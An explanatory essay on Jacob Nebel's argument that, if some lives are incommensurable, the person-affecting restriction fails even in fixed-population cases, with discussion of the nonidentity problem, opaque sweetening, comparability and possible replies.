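# Jacob Nebel's fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction

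## What is the person-affecting restriction, and why was it thought safe when the same people exist?

The person-affecting restriction says that one welfare distribution is better than another only if it is better for at least one person. Jacob Nebel (2019) formulates it this way in *A fixed-population problem for the person-affecting restriction*. A welfare distribution assigns each person who exists a welfare level, which represents how good that distribution is for her. The restriction is a principle in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that asks how to compare situations when our choices affect who will exist, how many people there will be and how well their lives will go.

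The words "only if" make this just a necessary condition, so if Ann gains from a change and Bob loses, the restriction leaves open whether the change is an improvement. "Better" and "better for" both mean better all things considered, not better in some respect. Because Nebel ranks distributions of welfare rather than whole outcomes, someone who thinks beauty or desert also makes the world better can still accept the restriction as a claim about welfare alone.

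Many philosophers state the principle using "worse" instead of "better". Derek Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, has a version on which an outcome cannot be worse if it would be worse for no one. The two versions are equivalent because, as Arrhenius (2015) points out in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, "worse" is the converse of "better". Suppose that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and that Y is worse than X. Then X is better than Y, so X is better for some person, and Y is worse for that person. The same argument with "better" and "worse" exchanged shows that the "worse" version implies the "better" version.

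### Origin and appeal

Discussions of the person-affecting restriction usually start with Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson wanted to defend utilitarianism, which judges acts by the general happiness, against the objection that it would oblige us to produce as many happy children as possible. He answered that a utilitarian duty arises only when an act would raise or lower some person's happiness.

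Narveson imagines a country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the country. The average will go up, but no Fervian will be any happier. The king has only changed the group over which he takes the average. Narveson thinks that the case for having a happy child rests on the same trick. If N people have an average happiness of 1 and a child arrives with a happiness of 2, the average rises to (N + 2)/(N + 1), which is more than 1. But the existing people are no happier, leaving aside any side effects on them. In his view, the child's happiness has not increased either, because there is no earlier or alternative state of the child with which to compare the present one.

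Narveson was writing mainly about duties, though he also denied that a universe with people in it would be morally better, as such, than one without. Parfit separates these two matters. On his "narrow deontic" principle, an act cannot be wrong if it would be worse for no one. His "narrow telic" principle, the one Nebel discusses, concerns outcomes. A person can hold either principle without the other. David Boonin, as Parfit reads him, accepts that some choices make things go much worse while being worse for no one, but denies that those choices are wrong.

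The restriction appeals to many people who are not committed to utilitarianism. If someone complains that things have got worse, it is natural to ask for whom, and answering "for nobody" sounds like withdrawing the complaint. Arrhenius notes the suggestion that arguments across moral philosophy, political theory and welfare economics presuppose the restriction. In an earlier paper, *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?* (2009), he suspected that much of its appeal comes from a weaker idea, that two outcomes can differ in value only if they differ in some human good. That idea excludes scenery and ecosystems as independent sources of value, but it does not require that any particular person be better off.

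Another close relative of the restriction is a principle that Larry Temkin, in a 1993 book on inequality, named "the slogan". It holds that one distribution can be better than another in some respect only if it is better for at least one person in some respect. Suppose that one person is at level 10 and another at level 5, and we lower the first to 5 without helping the second. A moderate egalitarian thinks that the result is better in one respect, because it is equal, but worse overall. Nebel observes that this view violates the slogan but not the restriction. Only a radical egalitarian, who thinks the equal distribution is better all things considered, has to reject the restriction as well. The slogan does not entail the restriction either, because a distribution can be better for someone in one respect without being better for her overall.

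### The nonidentity problem

Most of the problems for the restriction have come from variable-population cases, in which the distributions being compared contain different people or different numbers of people. The best known is the nonidentity problem. In Nebel's version, one distribution contains only Ann, at a positive welfare level x, and the other contains only Beth, at a higher level, x+.

| Distribution | Ann | Beth |
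|---|---|---|
| A | x | does not exist |
| B | does not exist | x+ |

Parfit gives a more realistic case. If Clare conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that will kill them at forty. If she waits two months, she will conceive a different child, who will live to eighty. Most of us think it would be worse if Clare did not wait. But the child she would conceive now would have a life well worth living, and would never exist if she waited.

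Many people likewise judge that B is better than A. This judgement conflicts with the restriction only if we add the premise that existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Without that premise, B might be better for Beth, though it is not better for Ann, who does not exist in B. John Broome defends the premise as follows. If it were better for Beth to live than never to have lived, then it would have been worse for her if she had never lived. But in that case there would have been no Beth for it to be worse for.

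One reply to the nonidentity problem is to reject the premise that existence cannot be better for a person than nonexistence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) reject it in *The Value of Existence*, and list Nils Holtug, Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler among those who agree. Their answer to Broome, which they had already given in *Better to be than not to be?* (2012), is that "better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and holds only if all three exist. States of affairs are abstract and exist whether or not they obtain, but a person exists only if she lives. So if Beth lives, her nonexistence *is* worse for her than her life. It does not follow that it *would have been* worse for her if she had never lived, because she would not have existed for the relation to hold. To give the comparison content, they suggest asking what a guardian angel who cares only about Beth would choose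 for her. The angel would presumably choose a good life for Beth over her never existing.

Bykvist (2007), in *The benefits of coming into existence*, takes the opposite view. He holds that by creating a person we can create things that are good for her, but that she is not better off than she would otherwise have been, because nothing has any value for her if she does not exist, not even neutral value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit a drawback of their own view. We normally infer from "this is better for her" that "the other would be worse for her", and they have to reject that inference when the other is nonexistence.

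Their reply also requires rewording the restriction. If A is what actually happens, Beth never exists and there is nobody for whom B is better, so the restriction still implies that B is not better than A. Arrhenius, building on a suggestion of Holtug's, therefore prefers a subjunctive wording, on which one outcome is better than another only if it would be better for someone who would exist if either of them came about. Beth would exist if B came about, so B can be better than A.

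David Heyd instead keeps the premise about existence and gives up the judgement about Ann and Beth. In *Genethics* (1992), he ties value to the needs, wants and ideals of actual human beings and denies that we can ascribe it "to the world". If he is right, there is no standpoint from which a world with Beth could be better than a world with Ann. In *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* (2009), he reviews the available responses and accepts all the consequences of the problem, including the unattractive ones.

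Some implications of the restriction are very unattractive. Suppose that present people will fare equally well whatever we do, and that the future will contain either people with excellent lives or different people with hellish ones. If we cannot compare existence with nonexistence, the restriction does not allow us to call the first future better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find it hard to believe that anyone would seriously accept this. Nebel calls Heyd's view radical, but he does not think we should dismiss it out of hand, since every view in population ethics seems to have highly counterintuitive implications.

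Parfit replaced the narrow principle with a "wide" one. Under the wide principle, an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than the other outcome would have benefited people, even if the people are different. A life at x benefits Ann less than a life at x+ would have benefited Beth, so A is in that way worse, although it is worse for nobody. This solution abandons the restriction, and Nebel sets it aside.

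### When the same people exist

All these disputes concern cases in which someone is missing from one of the distributions. In a fixed-population case, exactly the same people exist in every distribution. Each person therefore has a welfare level on both sides of the comparison, and a distribution is better for her if her level in it is higher. We don't have to compare a life with nonexistence, so Broome's argument and the answers to it do not apply. The subjunctive repair also makes no difference, and Parfit notes that narrow and wide principles about what is in one way worse coincide in these cases.

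A philosopher could therefore give up the general restriction because of Ann and Beth but keep a weaker one: if the same people exist in X and Y, then X is better than Y only if X is better for at least one of them. Nebel suspects that most philosophers would want to accept this, and he knew of no one who had found a distinctive or interesting implication of it. In their 2012 paper, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz called the restriction in same-people cases "quite straightforward and, we surmise, widely accepted". The exceptions they mentioned in their later chapter were views that most people reject, such as extreme forms of egalitarianism.

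For a classical utilitarian, who ranks distributions by their total welfare, the weaker restriction even looks provable. Suppose the same people exist in X and Y, and the total is greater in X. If X were better for no one, each person's level in X would be equal to or lower than her level in Y, so the total in X could not be greater. X must therefore be better for someone.

The proof includes an easily missed step from "not better for her" to "equally good or worse for her". This step is valid only if, for any two lives, the first is better for her than the second, worse for her, or equally good for her.

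### Incommensurable lives

Two lives are incommensurable in welfare, in Nebel's sense, when neither is at least as good as the other, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. His example is the life of a great philosopher and the life of a great artist. It is easy to believe that neither life is better, but harder to see why they are not equally good. We can test whether they are equal by imagining that the philosopher also has asthma, which makes her life slightly worse. If the two lives had been equally good, her life with asthma would have to be worse than the artist's. But that seems wrong, because asthma is too small a thing to settle a comparison between two such different lives. So the original lives were not equally good.

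The same test works with improvements, where it is called the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) gives the general form. Suppose neither of two options, A and B, is better than the other, and a third option, A+, is slightly better than A. If A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. So if A+ is not better than B, A and B are not equally good. Joseph Raz made the argument using a career in law and a career as a clarinettist, and versions of it for preferences go back to the 1950s.

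Philosophers use these terms differently. Some reserve "incommensurable" for things that we can rank but cannot measure on a common scale, and call Nebel's relation "incomparable". Ruth Chang thinks that options like Raz's two careers are comparable by a fourth relation, being "on a par". Lives that are on a par still count as incommensurable by Nebel's definition, because neither is at least as good as the other. Other philosophers attribute such cases to the vagueness of the word "better".

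Nebel's explanation for why welfare behaves like this is that incommensurability generally arises when we have to trade off several dimensions of value and there is more than one reasonable way to weigh them. Suppose welfare has two ingredients, understanding and creative achievement. The philosopher scores 9 and 5, and the artist 5 and 9. If understanding gets a weight of 0.6 and achievement 0.4, the philosopher is ahead by 7.4 to 6.6. If we reverse the weights, the artist is ahead by the same margin. Suppose also that both weightings are permissible, and that one life is at least as good as another only when every permissible weighting ranks it at least as high. Then neither life is at least as good as the other. If asthma takes 0.2 off the philosopher's total, she still leads on the first weighting, by 7.2 to 6.6, and still trails on the second, so it remains true that neither life is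 at least as good as the other.

Incommensurable welfare levels are most obviously possible on pluralist theories, on which welfare has several ingredients. But Nebel thinks that even hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count, may allow them. A pleasure has both an intensity and a duration, and there may be no precise rate at which one makes up for the other. Intensity may itself have several dimensions, which pleasures of different kinds have in different ways. Nebel thinks there probably are incommensurable welfare levels. He expects many defenders of the restriction to agree, and those who disagree will have reasons unrelated to the restriction.

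## How does Nebel's argument work?

Nebel imagines two people, the identical twins Cat and Dana, and four welfare levels. The levels x+ and y+ belong to the great philosopher and the great artist, and x and y are the levels of the same two lives with asthma. He assumes that

- x+ is better than x;
- y+ is better than y;
- x is incommensurable with y and with y+;
- y is incommensurable with x and with x+.

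It follows that x+ and y+ are incommensurable. If x+ were at least as good as y+, it would be better than y, which the last assumption rules out. If y+ were at least as good as x+, it would be better than x, which the third assumption rules out.

The argument compares three distributions.

| Distribution | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| C | x | y |
| C′ | y | x |
| D | y+ | x+ |

In C, Cat is a philosopher with asthma and Dana is an artist with asthma. In C′ they have swapped lives, so Cat's life is just like Dana's in C, and Dana's is just like Cat's in C. (This is easier to imagine if they are twins.) In D they have the same careers as in C′, but neither has asthma.

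Nebel finds it intuitive that D is better than C. Each contains one great philosopher and one great artist, and in D both of them are healthy. But D is not better for either person. Cat has x in C and y+ in D, Dana has y in C and x+ in D, and in each case the two levels are incommensurable. The person-affecting restriction therefore implies that D is not better than C, even though the same two people exist in both.

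Under the restriction, C cannot be better than D, because D is worse for neither twin. A defender of the restriction could say that C and D are equally good or incommensurable, but both answers conflict with the intuition.

### The derivation

Someone who already accepts the restriction might not trust an intuition about a single case, so Nebel derives the same verdict from three general principles.

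The first principle is minimal anonymity. Two distributions are equally good if they contain the same people, are permutations of each other, and no one in either is better off than anyone else. C and C′ differ only in which twin has x and which has y. Since x and y are incommensurable, neither twin is better off than the other, so C and C′ are equally good. The rationale is that if we care equally about Cat and Dana, we should not mind which of them is the philosopher.

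The next step is to compare C′ with D using Minimal Pareto, the principle that if the same people exist, and no one is better off than anyone else, a distribution that is better for each person is better. Cat has y in C′ and y+ in D, and Dana has x in C′ and x+ in D, so D is better than C′. It would be strange for defenders of the restriction to deny this, since they think a distribution can be better only if it is better for someone, and D is better than C′ for everyone.

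Nebel then uses the transitivity of "at least as good as" to show that D is better than C. D is at least as good as C′, and C′ is at least as good as C, so D is at least as good as C. To show that D is better, we also have to show that C is not at least as good as D. Suppose it were. Since C′ is at least as good as C, C′ would then be at least as good as D by transitivity. But D is better than C′, so C cannot be at least as good as D, and D is better than C.

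### Why the principles are so narrow

Under a stronger anonymity principle, all permutations would be equally good, including those in which some people are much better off than others. Nebel is inclined to accept this principle, but he mentions several kinds of case that might make others hesitate.

One case involves an infinite population with a person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero, where person n has welfare n. If we raise everyone's welfare by one, the result is better for every person. But it contains exactly the same welfare levels as before, so the stronger principle implies that it is no improvement.

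Another case involves chances. We could give a benefit to Ann, or toss a coin to decide whether Ann or Bob gets it. Either way, exactly one of them gets the benefit, but many people think tossing the coin is fairer. In other cases, a few people bear much larger burdens than others. Suppose a hundred people have welfare levels from 1 to 100, and everyone moves up by one except the person at the top, who falls from 100 to 1. The levels are the same as before, but one person has lost 99 so that the others could gain 1 each.

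None of these worries applies to C and C′. The distributions involve only two people and no element of chance, and moving from one to the other makes neither twin worse off. Cat and Dana also exist in all three distributions, so the argument doesn't require impartiality between actual people and merely possible ones, which some person-affecting theorists, such as Josh Parsons, deny we must have.

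Minimal Pareto is also acceptable to more people because it applies only when no one is better off than anyone else. An extreme egalitarian might think that a gain for everyone makes things worse if it greatly widens the gap between rich and poor, but that is no reason to reject minimal Pareto.

### An example with two ingredients

A numerical example shows that the four assumptions are consistent and makes it easier to see what is better about D. Suppose again that welfare consists of understanding and creative achievement, but that these have no weights. One life is better than another if and only if it is at least as high on both ingredients and higher on at least one. Let x = (10, 4), x+ = (11, 5), y = (4, 10) and y+ = (5, 11), where the first number gives the level of understanding and the second the level of creative achievement.

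| Lives compared | Understanding | Creative achievement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x+ and x | 11 > 10 | 5 > 4 | x+ is better |
| y+ and y | 5 > 4 | 11 > 10 | y+ is better |
| x and y | 10 > 4 | 4 < 10 | incommensurable |
| x and y+ | 10 > 5 | 4 < 11 | incommensurable |
| x+ and y | 11 > 4 | 5 < 10 | incommensurable |
| x+ and y+ | 11 > 5 | 5 < 11 | incommensurable |

If we move from C to D, Cat loses 5 units of understanding and gains 7 of creative achievement, while Dana gains 7 of understanding and loses 5 of creative achievement. Neither twin's life becomes better, because each twin loses some of one ingredient. But together the twins have 14 units of each ingredient in C and 16 in D. These larger totals are what is better about D, although we can't name anyone for whom D is better.

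The derivation doesn't require us to add Cat's understanding to Dana's, which a defender of the restriction may object makes no sense. Minimal Pareto compares each twin's life in D only with her own life in C′, which is lower by 1 on both ingredients. Minimal anonymity compares C and C′, which contain exactly the same lives.

### A leaner version, and what happens without incommensurability

Adler (2024) shows in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology* that improving one of the two lives is enough. His version needs only three levels: x, x+ and y, where x+ is better than x and both are incommensurable with y. It applies to the twins as follows.

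| Distribution | Cat | Dana |
|---|---|---|
| E | x | y |
| F | x+ | y |
| G | y | x+ |

F is better than E, because it is better for Cat and the same for Dana. G is a permutation of F, so the two are equally good. By transitivity, G is better than E. But Cat has x in E and y in G, and Dana has y in E and x+ in G, so G is not better than E for either of them.

This version needs a stronger principle than Minimal Pareto, which does not apply to E and F because Dana gains nothing. Adler relies on Strong Pareto, which says that a distribution is better if it is better for at least one person and at least as good for everyone else. Strong Pareto is still very plausible, and this version shows how little incommensurability the problem requires. One pair of lives is enough, provided that a slight improvement to one of them leaves the two incommensurable.

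Adler also proves that the problem disappears if there are no incommensurable lives. Suppose that the ranking of lives is complete in this sense, and that no one is better off in X than in Y. Since the ranking is complete, everyone must be at least as well off in Y as in X. There are two possibilities:

- Everyone is equally well off in both. X and Y are then equally good, by a principle called Pareto Indifference.
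- Someone is better off in Y, and everyone else is at least as well off there. Y is then better, by Strong Pareto.

X is not better than Y in either case. So X can be better than Y only if it is better for someone, which is the person-affecting restriction. Unlike the proof for classical utilitarianism, this one doesn't add up people's welfare, so it also works for people who give extra weight to the worse off, as long as they accept the two Pareto principles.

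If some lives are incommensurable, the proof fails at the same step as the utilitarian one. Neither twin is better off in D than in C, but neither is at least as well off in C as in D. The Pareto principles that seemed to support the restriction therefore don't imply it when lives are incommensurable. Adler wants to rank outcomes by people's gains and losses, and he accepts that his approach requires giving up the restriction if welfare is incomplete.

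### Opaque sweetening

Nebel based the choice between C and D on a puzzle about rational choice known as "opaque sweetening". Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers someone who has no preference between A and B. She prefers A with a small bonus (A+) to A, and B with the bonus (B+) to B, but she still has no preference between A+ and B, or between B+ and A.

In one of his examples, A is a skiing holiday and B is a beach holiday. A fair coin toss decided which holiday's voucher went into which of two closed boxes, and the chooser doesn't know how the coin landed. The larger box also contains a dollar. Doody (2019) sets out the example in full in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*.

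| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Regular box | B | A |
| Larger box | A+ | B+ |

The larger box offers the same chances of the same holidays, plus a dollar, which suggests that she is rationally required to take it. But she also knows that however the coin landed, she would not prefer the contents of the larger box to those of the regular one. If we replace heads with Cat and tails with Dana, the regular box corresponds to C and the larger box to D. The argument for requiring the larger box is based on everything each option offers, regardless of which state it comes in. The argument against requiring it is based on comparing the options state by state, just as the restriction involves comparing distributions person by person.

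Hare cautiously favours a view he calls Prospectism, on which the chooser must take the larger box. We consider every way of completing her preferences, so that each holiday gets a definite value, and calculate the expected value of each box. If the skiing holiday is worth a and the beach holiday b, the regular box is worth (a + b)/2. The larger box is worth that plus the value of the dollar, so it has the higher expected value whatever a and b are.

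Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, defend the same choice with a different argument. They add a third gamble, which corresponds to C′. In the box example, it gives A on heads and B on tails, without the dollar. The larger box is better than this gamble in both states. If the chooser is indifferent between the gamble and the regular box, transitivity requires her to prefer the larger box to the regular one. The difficult step is to show that she should be indifferent, because she cannot rank the holidays that heads and tails would bring her.

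To show this, they use the Sure-Thing Principle: when comparing two gambles, we can ignore any states in which both have the same outcome. They also assume that swapping two outcomes between equally likely states makes no difference if one outcome is at least as good as the other in every respect the chooser cares about. This assumption never applies to incommensurable outcomes. Suppose that the chooser cannot rank an apple and an orange, but that poison is worse than both in every respect, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states.

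| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | orange | poison |
| 2 | poison | orange | apple |
| 3 | orange | poison | apple |
| 4 | orange | apple | poison |

Each gamble after the first is the previous one with poison and a piece of fruit swapped. The chooser should therefore be indifferent between gambles 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 3 and 4. By transitivity, she should be indifferent between 1 and 4. Both give poison in state 3, so we can ignore that state. She should then be indifferent between getting an apple in state 1 and an orange in state 2, and getting the reverse.

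### How far does the analogy go?

We can turn this into an argument for minimal anonymity by replacing the three states with three people. Suppose that it doesn't matter which of two people has a good life and which has a wretched one, and that we can ignore anyone whose welfare is the same in both distributions. Three swaps then show that it doesn't matter whether Cat has x and Dana y, or the reverse. But these premises are stronger than Nebel's. The first involves people with very unequal welfare, which minimal anonymity was meant to avoid. Egalitarians who care how people fare compared with others may reject the second. The argument will help persuade people who already accept impartiality between good and bad lives but wonder whether it extends to incommensurable ones.

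In the debate about gambles, Francis and Gustafsson show that comparing options one state at a time can lead to cycles. This happens if we treat a state as neutral whenever the chooser has no preference between its outcomes, and rank the options by the other states. Suppose there are three equally likely states and the gambles are (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+). The first beats the second because it is better in state 1 and the chooser has no preference in the other states. In the same way, the second beats the third because of state 2, and the third beats the first because of state 3.

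In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) draw the same lesson about people. We cannot say that a distribution is better whenever it is better for someone and worse for no one, because a distribution that is not worse for a person may be incommensurable for them with the alternative. A Pareto principle has to require that the distribution be at least as good for everyone. They agree with Nebel that we should give up the person-affecting restriction.

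Doody objects that Prospectism can require an option that might turn out worse than the alternative and cannot turn out better. For example, (A, A+, B+) has better prospects than (A+, B, A), but it is worse in state 1, and the chooser has no preference between the two options in the other states. It would be hard to accept the corresponding claim about people, that a distribution could be better overall even though it was worse for one person and better for nobody. Nebel's premises do not imply this. In the corresponding distribution (x+, y, x), the first person is better off than the third, so neither minimal anonymity nor minimal Pareto applies.

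In one respect, Nebel's case is easier to defend than the gamble. The chooser has a reason not to care about the dollar, because she would have no preference between the boxes if she knew what was in them. There is nothing comparable to find out about Cat and Dana, since we already know who will lead which life, and in D both improved lives are certain to be lived. So someone who thinks it is rational to take the regular box can still agree that D is better than C.

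It is harder in another respect. Heads and tails have no interests, and the same person gets the holiday either way. But Cat and Dana are different people, and neither is better off if we choose D because of the lives it contains. A defender of the restriction can therefore take the larger box and still deny that C and C′ are equally good.

Hare's later work shows why this difference matters. A Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2013 book, *The Limits of Kindness*, describes a rescue in which rowing left will save one person in three hours and rowing right will save another in two and a half. If the rescuer doesn't know who is where, and each person is equally likely to be in either place, rowing right gives everyone a better prospect. This reasoning is compatible with a person-affecting outlook, because someone's prospects improve. It does not apply to D, where we know which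 life each twin will lead. When we know who gets what, Hare argues for impartiality separately, using long chains of slightly different possible people.

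## Which premise could a defender of the restriction reject?

The derivation relies on minimal Pareto, transitivity, minimal anonymity and the existence of incommensurable lives. Anyone who wants to keep the person-affecting restriction, even only for fixed-population cases, has to reject at least one of these premises.

### Minimal Pareto and transitivity

Nebel assumes that no defender of the restriction will reject minimal Pareto, but transitivity has had serious critics. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that A can be better than B, and B better than Z, without A being better than Z. Nebel thinks their arguments fail, and has replied to them elsewhere. If the restriction itself violated transitivity, he would consider that a decisive reason to reject it. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, treat transitivity as part of the logic of comparative words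 in general. If someone told us that the soup was better than the salad, the salad better than the dessert, and the soup not better than the dessert, we would react much as if they had contradicted themselves. Even without knowing what "glof" means, we can infer that if John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, then John is glofer than Fred.

A more modest response is that the comparison between two distributions depends on which others are available. On this view, C′ may be irrelevant if we can only choose between C and D. But this protects the restriction only in part. If all three distributions are available, minimal anonymity and minimal Pareto are as plausible as before. Together with transitivity, they imply that D is better than C relative to those three options, even though D is better for neither twin.

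### Are all lives comparable?

Nebel's argument assumes that some lives are incommensurable, but he later co-wrote *The case for comparability*, which argues that none are. Its central principle, Comparability, is that for any adjective F with a comparative form, if x and y are each at least as F as themselves, then at least one of them is at least as F as the other. The self-comparison condition excludes things to which the adjective doesn't apply. The square root of two is not at least as tall as itself, so the principle doesn't require it to be comparable in height to the Eiffel Tower. But the philosopher's life and the artist's life are each at least as good as themselves, so Comparability implies that at least one is at least as good as the other.

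The main argument for Comparability comes from ordinary inferences. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's paper is better. But if the two papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Papers can be good in many ways, so they are the sort of thing that philosophers expect to be incommensurable, yet the inference seems valid. The same is true of the inference from "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's" to "Kyle's paper is at least as good as Taylor's". Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation is that Comparability is true.

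They consider a rival explanation for why the second inference seems valid. "No better than" often suggests "equally good", so we may accept the conclusion only because we read the premise that way. But then it should seem just as valid to infer from "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's" that Taylor's paper isn't worse than Kyle's, and it doesn't.

Dorr and colleagues also answer some apparent counterexamples. *Reasons and Persons* may be more edifying than *The Lord of the Rings* but less entertaining, so neither book is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. They reply that "at least as edifying and entertaining as" joins two comparisons with "and", and so isn't a genuine comparative of the kind they have in mind. One could say the same about the numerical example of Cat and Dana, in which one life counted as at least as good as another only if it was at least as high on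 both understanding and creative achievement. That rule determines when one life is ahead in both respects, but it may not determine when it is better.

Dorr and colleagues give a further argument using Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose that x and its slight improvement x+ are both incommensurable with y, and that x+ is good but x is not. If y is good, it is better than x. If y is not good, x+ is better than y. Either way, y is comparable with one of them, which contradicts the supposition. If the line between good and not good falls somewhere else, we can run the same argument with "very good" or "extremely good".

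*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility of incomparable value. There is room to doubt the principle. Most people on either side can agree that if x is good and y is at least as good as x, then y is good too. It follows that if x is good and y isn't, y is not at least as good as x. But to conclude that x is better than y, we have to assume that they are comparable, which is the point in dispute. The argument from "isn't as good as", however, doesn't need Strong Monotonicity. Someone who believes in incommensurable lives still has to accept that the philosopher's life isn't as good as the artist's and that the artist's isn't as good as the philosopher's, which sounds like a contradiction.

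Adler proves that the restriction holds in fixed-population cases, given Comparability and his Pareto principles. A defender can accept Comparability without comparing existence with nonexistence. The principle applies only if never existing is at least as good for Beth as never existing, and a philosopher who thinks that nothing has any value for someone who never exists can deny that.

The drawback of Comparability is that it has surprising consequences outside ethics. In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) use it to argue that everyone, rational or not, has complete preferences, and that there is almost always a unique thing we ought to do. They accept these conclusions but acknowledge that other philosophers may treat them as reasons to reject Comparability. In his original paper, Nebel also noted that it would be surprising if defenders of the restriction had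 to deny that incommensurable lives exist.

### An argument from lotteries

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears give a different argument against incommensurable lives, based on two principles about lotteries. According to Negative Dominance, one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. Under Personal Good, one lottery is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones.

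Suppose that x and x+ are both incommensurable with y, and that we toss a fair coin.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat x, Dana y | Cat y, Dana x |
| 2 | Cat x+, Dana x | Cat y, Dana y |

Lottery 1 gives Cat an even chance of x or y, and Lottery 2 gives her an even chance of x+ or y. Dana has an even chance of x or y in both. Personal Good therefore implies that Lottery 2 is better.

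But no outcome of Lottery 2 seems better than any outcome of Lottery 1. If Lottery 2 lands tails, both twins have y. Each outcome of Lottery 1 differs from this only in giving one twin x, which is incommensurable with y. Tarsney and his coauthors assume that when two outcomes differ only in one person's life, and her two lives are incommensurable, the outcomes are too. The heads case is less simple because Cat has x+. They argue that if the outcome in which both twins have x is incommensurable with both outcomes of Lottery 1, it should remain so after a small enough improvement. Negative Dominance then implies that Lottery 2 is not better than Lottery 1. If we keep both principles, we have to deny that lives can be incommensurable.

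Unlike Nebel's puzzle, this one isn't solved by giving up the person-affecting restriction. The assumption about outcomes that differ in one person's life is much weaker than the restriction and is compatible with minimal anonymity, Pareto and transitivity. The puzzle doesn't use anonymity either, so denying that C and C′ are equally good would not help.

A defender of the restriction might welcome the argument, since Personal Good expresses the same concern with how things go for each person. If the argument succeeds, Nebel's case can't arise, because no lives have the welfare levels it requires.

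Whether it succeeds depends largely on Personal Good. Some egalitarians will reject that principle because they prefer a lottery that guarantees equality to one that gives everybody a slightly better chance but guarantees inequality. Tarsney and his coauthors point out that this objection has no obvious connection with incommensurability, and that we can adapt their case so that the lottery favoured by Personal Good is no less equal. A more serious worry is that their two principles can conflict in cases with infinitely many possible outcomes, even when all lives are comparable. So at least one of them is not universally true, which makes it less clear that we should trust both in the coin case. It also seems odd that principles about lotteries should settle how an artist's life compares with a philosopher's.

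### If the comparisons are only vague

If one of the two lives must be at least as good as the other, we need to explain why it is so hard to say which. Dorr and colleagues think that philosophers often overlook vagueness and say that x is not at least as good as y when they are entitled to say only that it is not *definitely* at least as good.

To see how this affects Nebel's case, suppose the two ingredients of welfare, understanding and creative achievement, have weights w and 1 − w. In the move from C to D, Cat loses 5 units of understanding and gains 7 of creative achievement, so her welfare changes by −5w + 7(1 − w), which is 7 − 12w. Dana's changes by 7w − 5(1 − w), which is 12w − 5. The total rises by 2 whatever the value of w.

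| w | Change for Cat | Change for Dana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +3.4 | −1.4 | +2 |
| 0.5 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| 0.7 | −1.4 | +3.4 | +2 |

Cat gains when w is below 7/12, and Dana gains when it is above 5/12. So on every weighting, at least one of them gains. But if the reasonable weightings run from 0.3 to 0.7, neither twin gains on all of them.

Suppose that these weightings are different ways of making the vague phrase "better for" precise, and that a claim is definitely true when it is true on all of them. Then it is definitely true that D is better for someone, although there is no one for whom D is definitely better. The restriction requires only that D be better for someone, so a defender can keep it and still say that D is better than C.

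The restriction does lose some of its appeal, because we can say only that things are better for at least one of the twins, and no further information about their lives would tell us which. A defender who wants a definite beneficiary needs a stronger principle, on which D can be better only if there is someone for whom it is definitely better. Nebel's case is a counterexample to that principle.

Vagueness also affects the argument that D is better. Minimal anonymity applies only when no one is better off than anyone else, but on every weighting except w = 0.5, one twin is better off than the other in C. When w is 0.3, for example, x is worth 5.8 and y is worth 8.2. To show that C and C′ are equally good, we therefore need a principle that covers swaps between unequal lives. That principle is stronger than minimal anonymity, but not very controversial when only two people are involved and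 one gains exactly what the other loses.

Suppose instead that the weightings are several permissible standards, and a life is better for someone only when all of them agree, as in the earlier explanation of incommensurability. Then D is better for no one, and the restriction fails. Its defender could adopt a weaker principle, on which one distribution is better than another only if, on every permissible weighting, it is better for someone. That person could differ from one weighting to another.

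This principle allows D to be better than C, but still implies that making the better off worse off without helping anyone can't make things better. A classical utilitarian can also prove it if there are several permissible weightings, since the total can't be higher on a given weighting unless someone is better off on that weighting. But the principle replaces the restriction, and it helps only if we apply the same weighting to both twins. If understanding could have a weight of 0.7 in Cat's life and 0.3 in Dana's, each of them would lose 1.4 in the move from C to D. Someone who thinks that the right weighting depends on a person's own values may be unable to use the principle.

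### Rejecting minimal anonymity

Nebel considers minimal anonymity the least implausible premise to reject. Some defenders of the restriction already refuse to compare the distribution containing Ann with the one containing Beth, because they think it matters which people exist. They may also think it matters which people lead which lives.

Some philosophers go further and say that minimal anonymity is contrary to the spirit of the restriction. They take that spirit to include the claim that two distributions can be equally good only if they are equally good for someone. Nebel disagrees. Many person-affecting theorists would say that (x, x+) and (x+, x) are equally good, even though each person is better off in one than in the other.

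A defender could reject minimal anonymity without favouring either twin. They could still accept relative anonymity, the weaker principle that permuting two distributions in the same way doesn't change how they compare. Swapping the twins turns C into C′ and C′ into C, so C is at least as good as C′ if and only if C′ is at least as good as C. Relative anonymity therefore allows C and C′ to be either equally good, if both claims are true, or incommensurable, if neither is. If they are incommensurable, the derivation fails, because D may be better than C′ but incommensurable with C.

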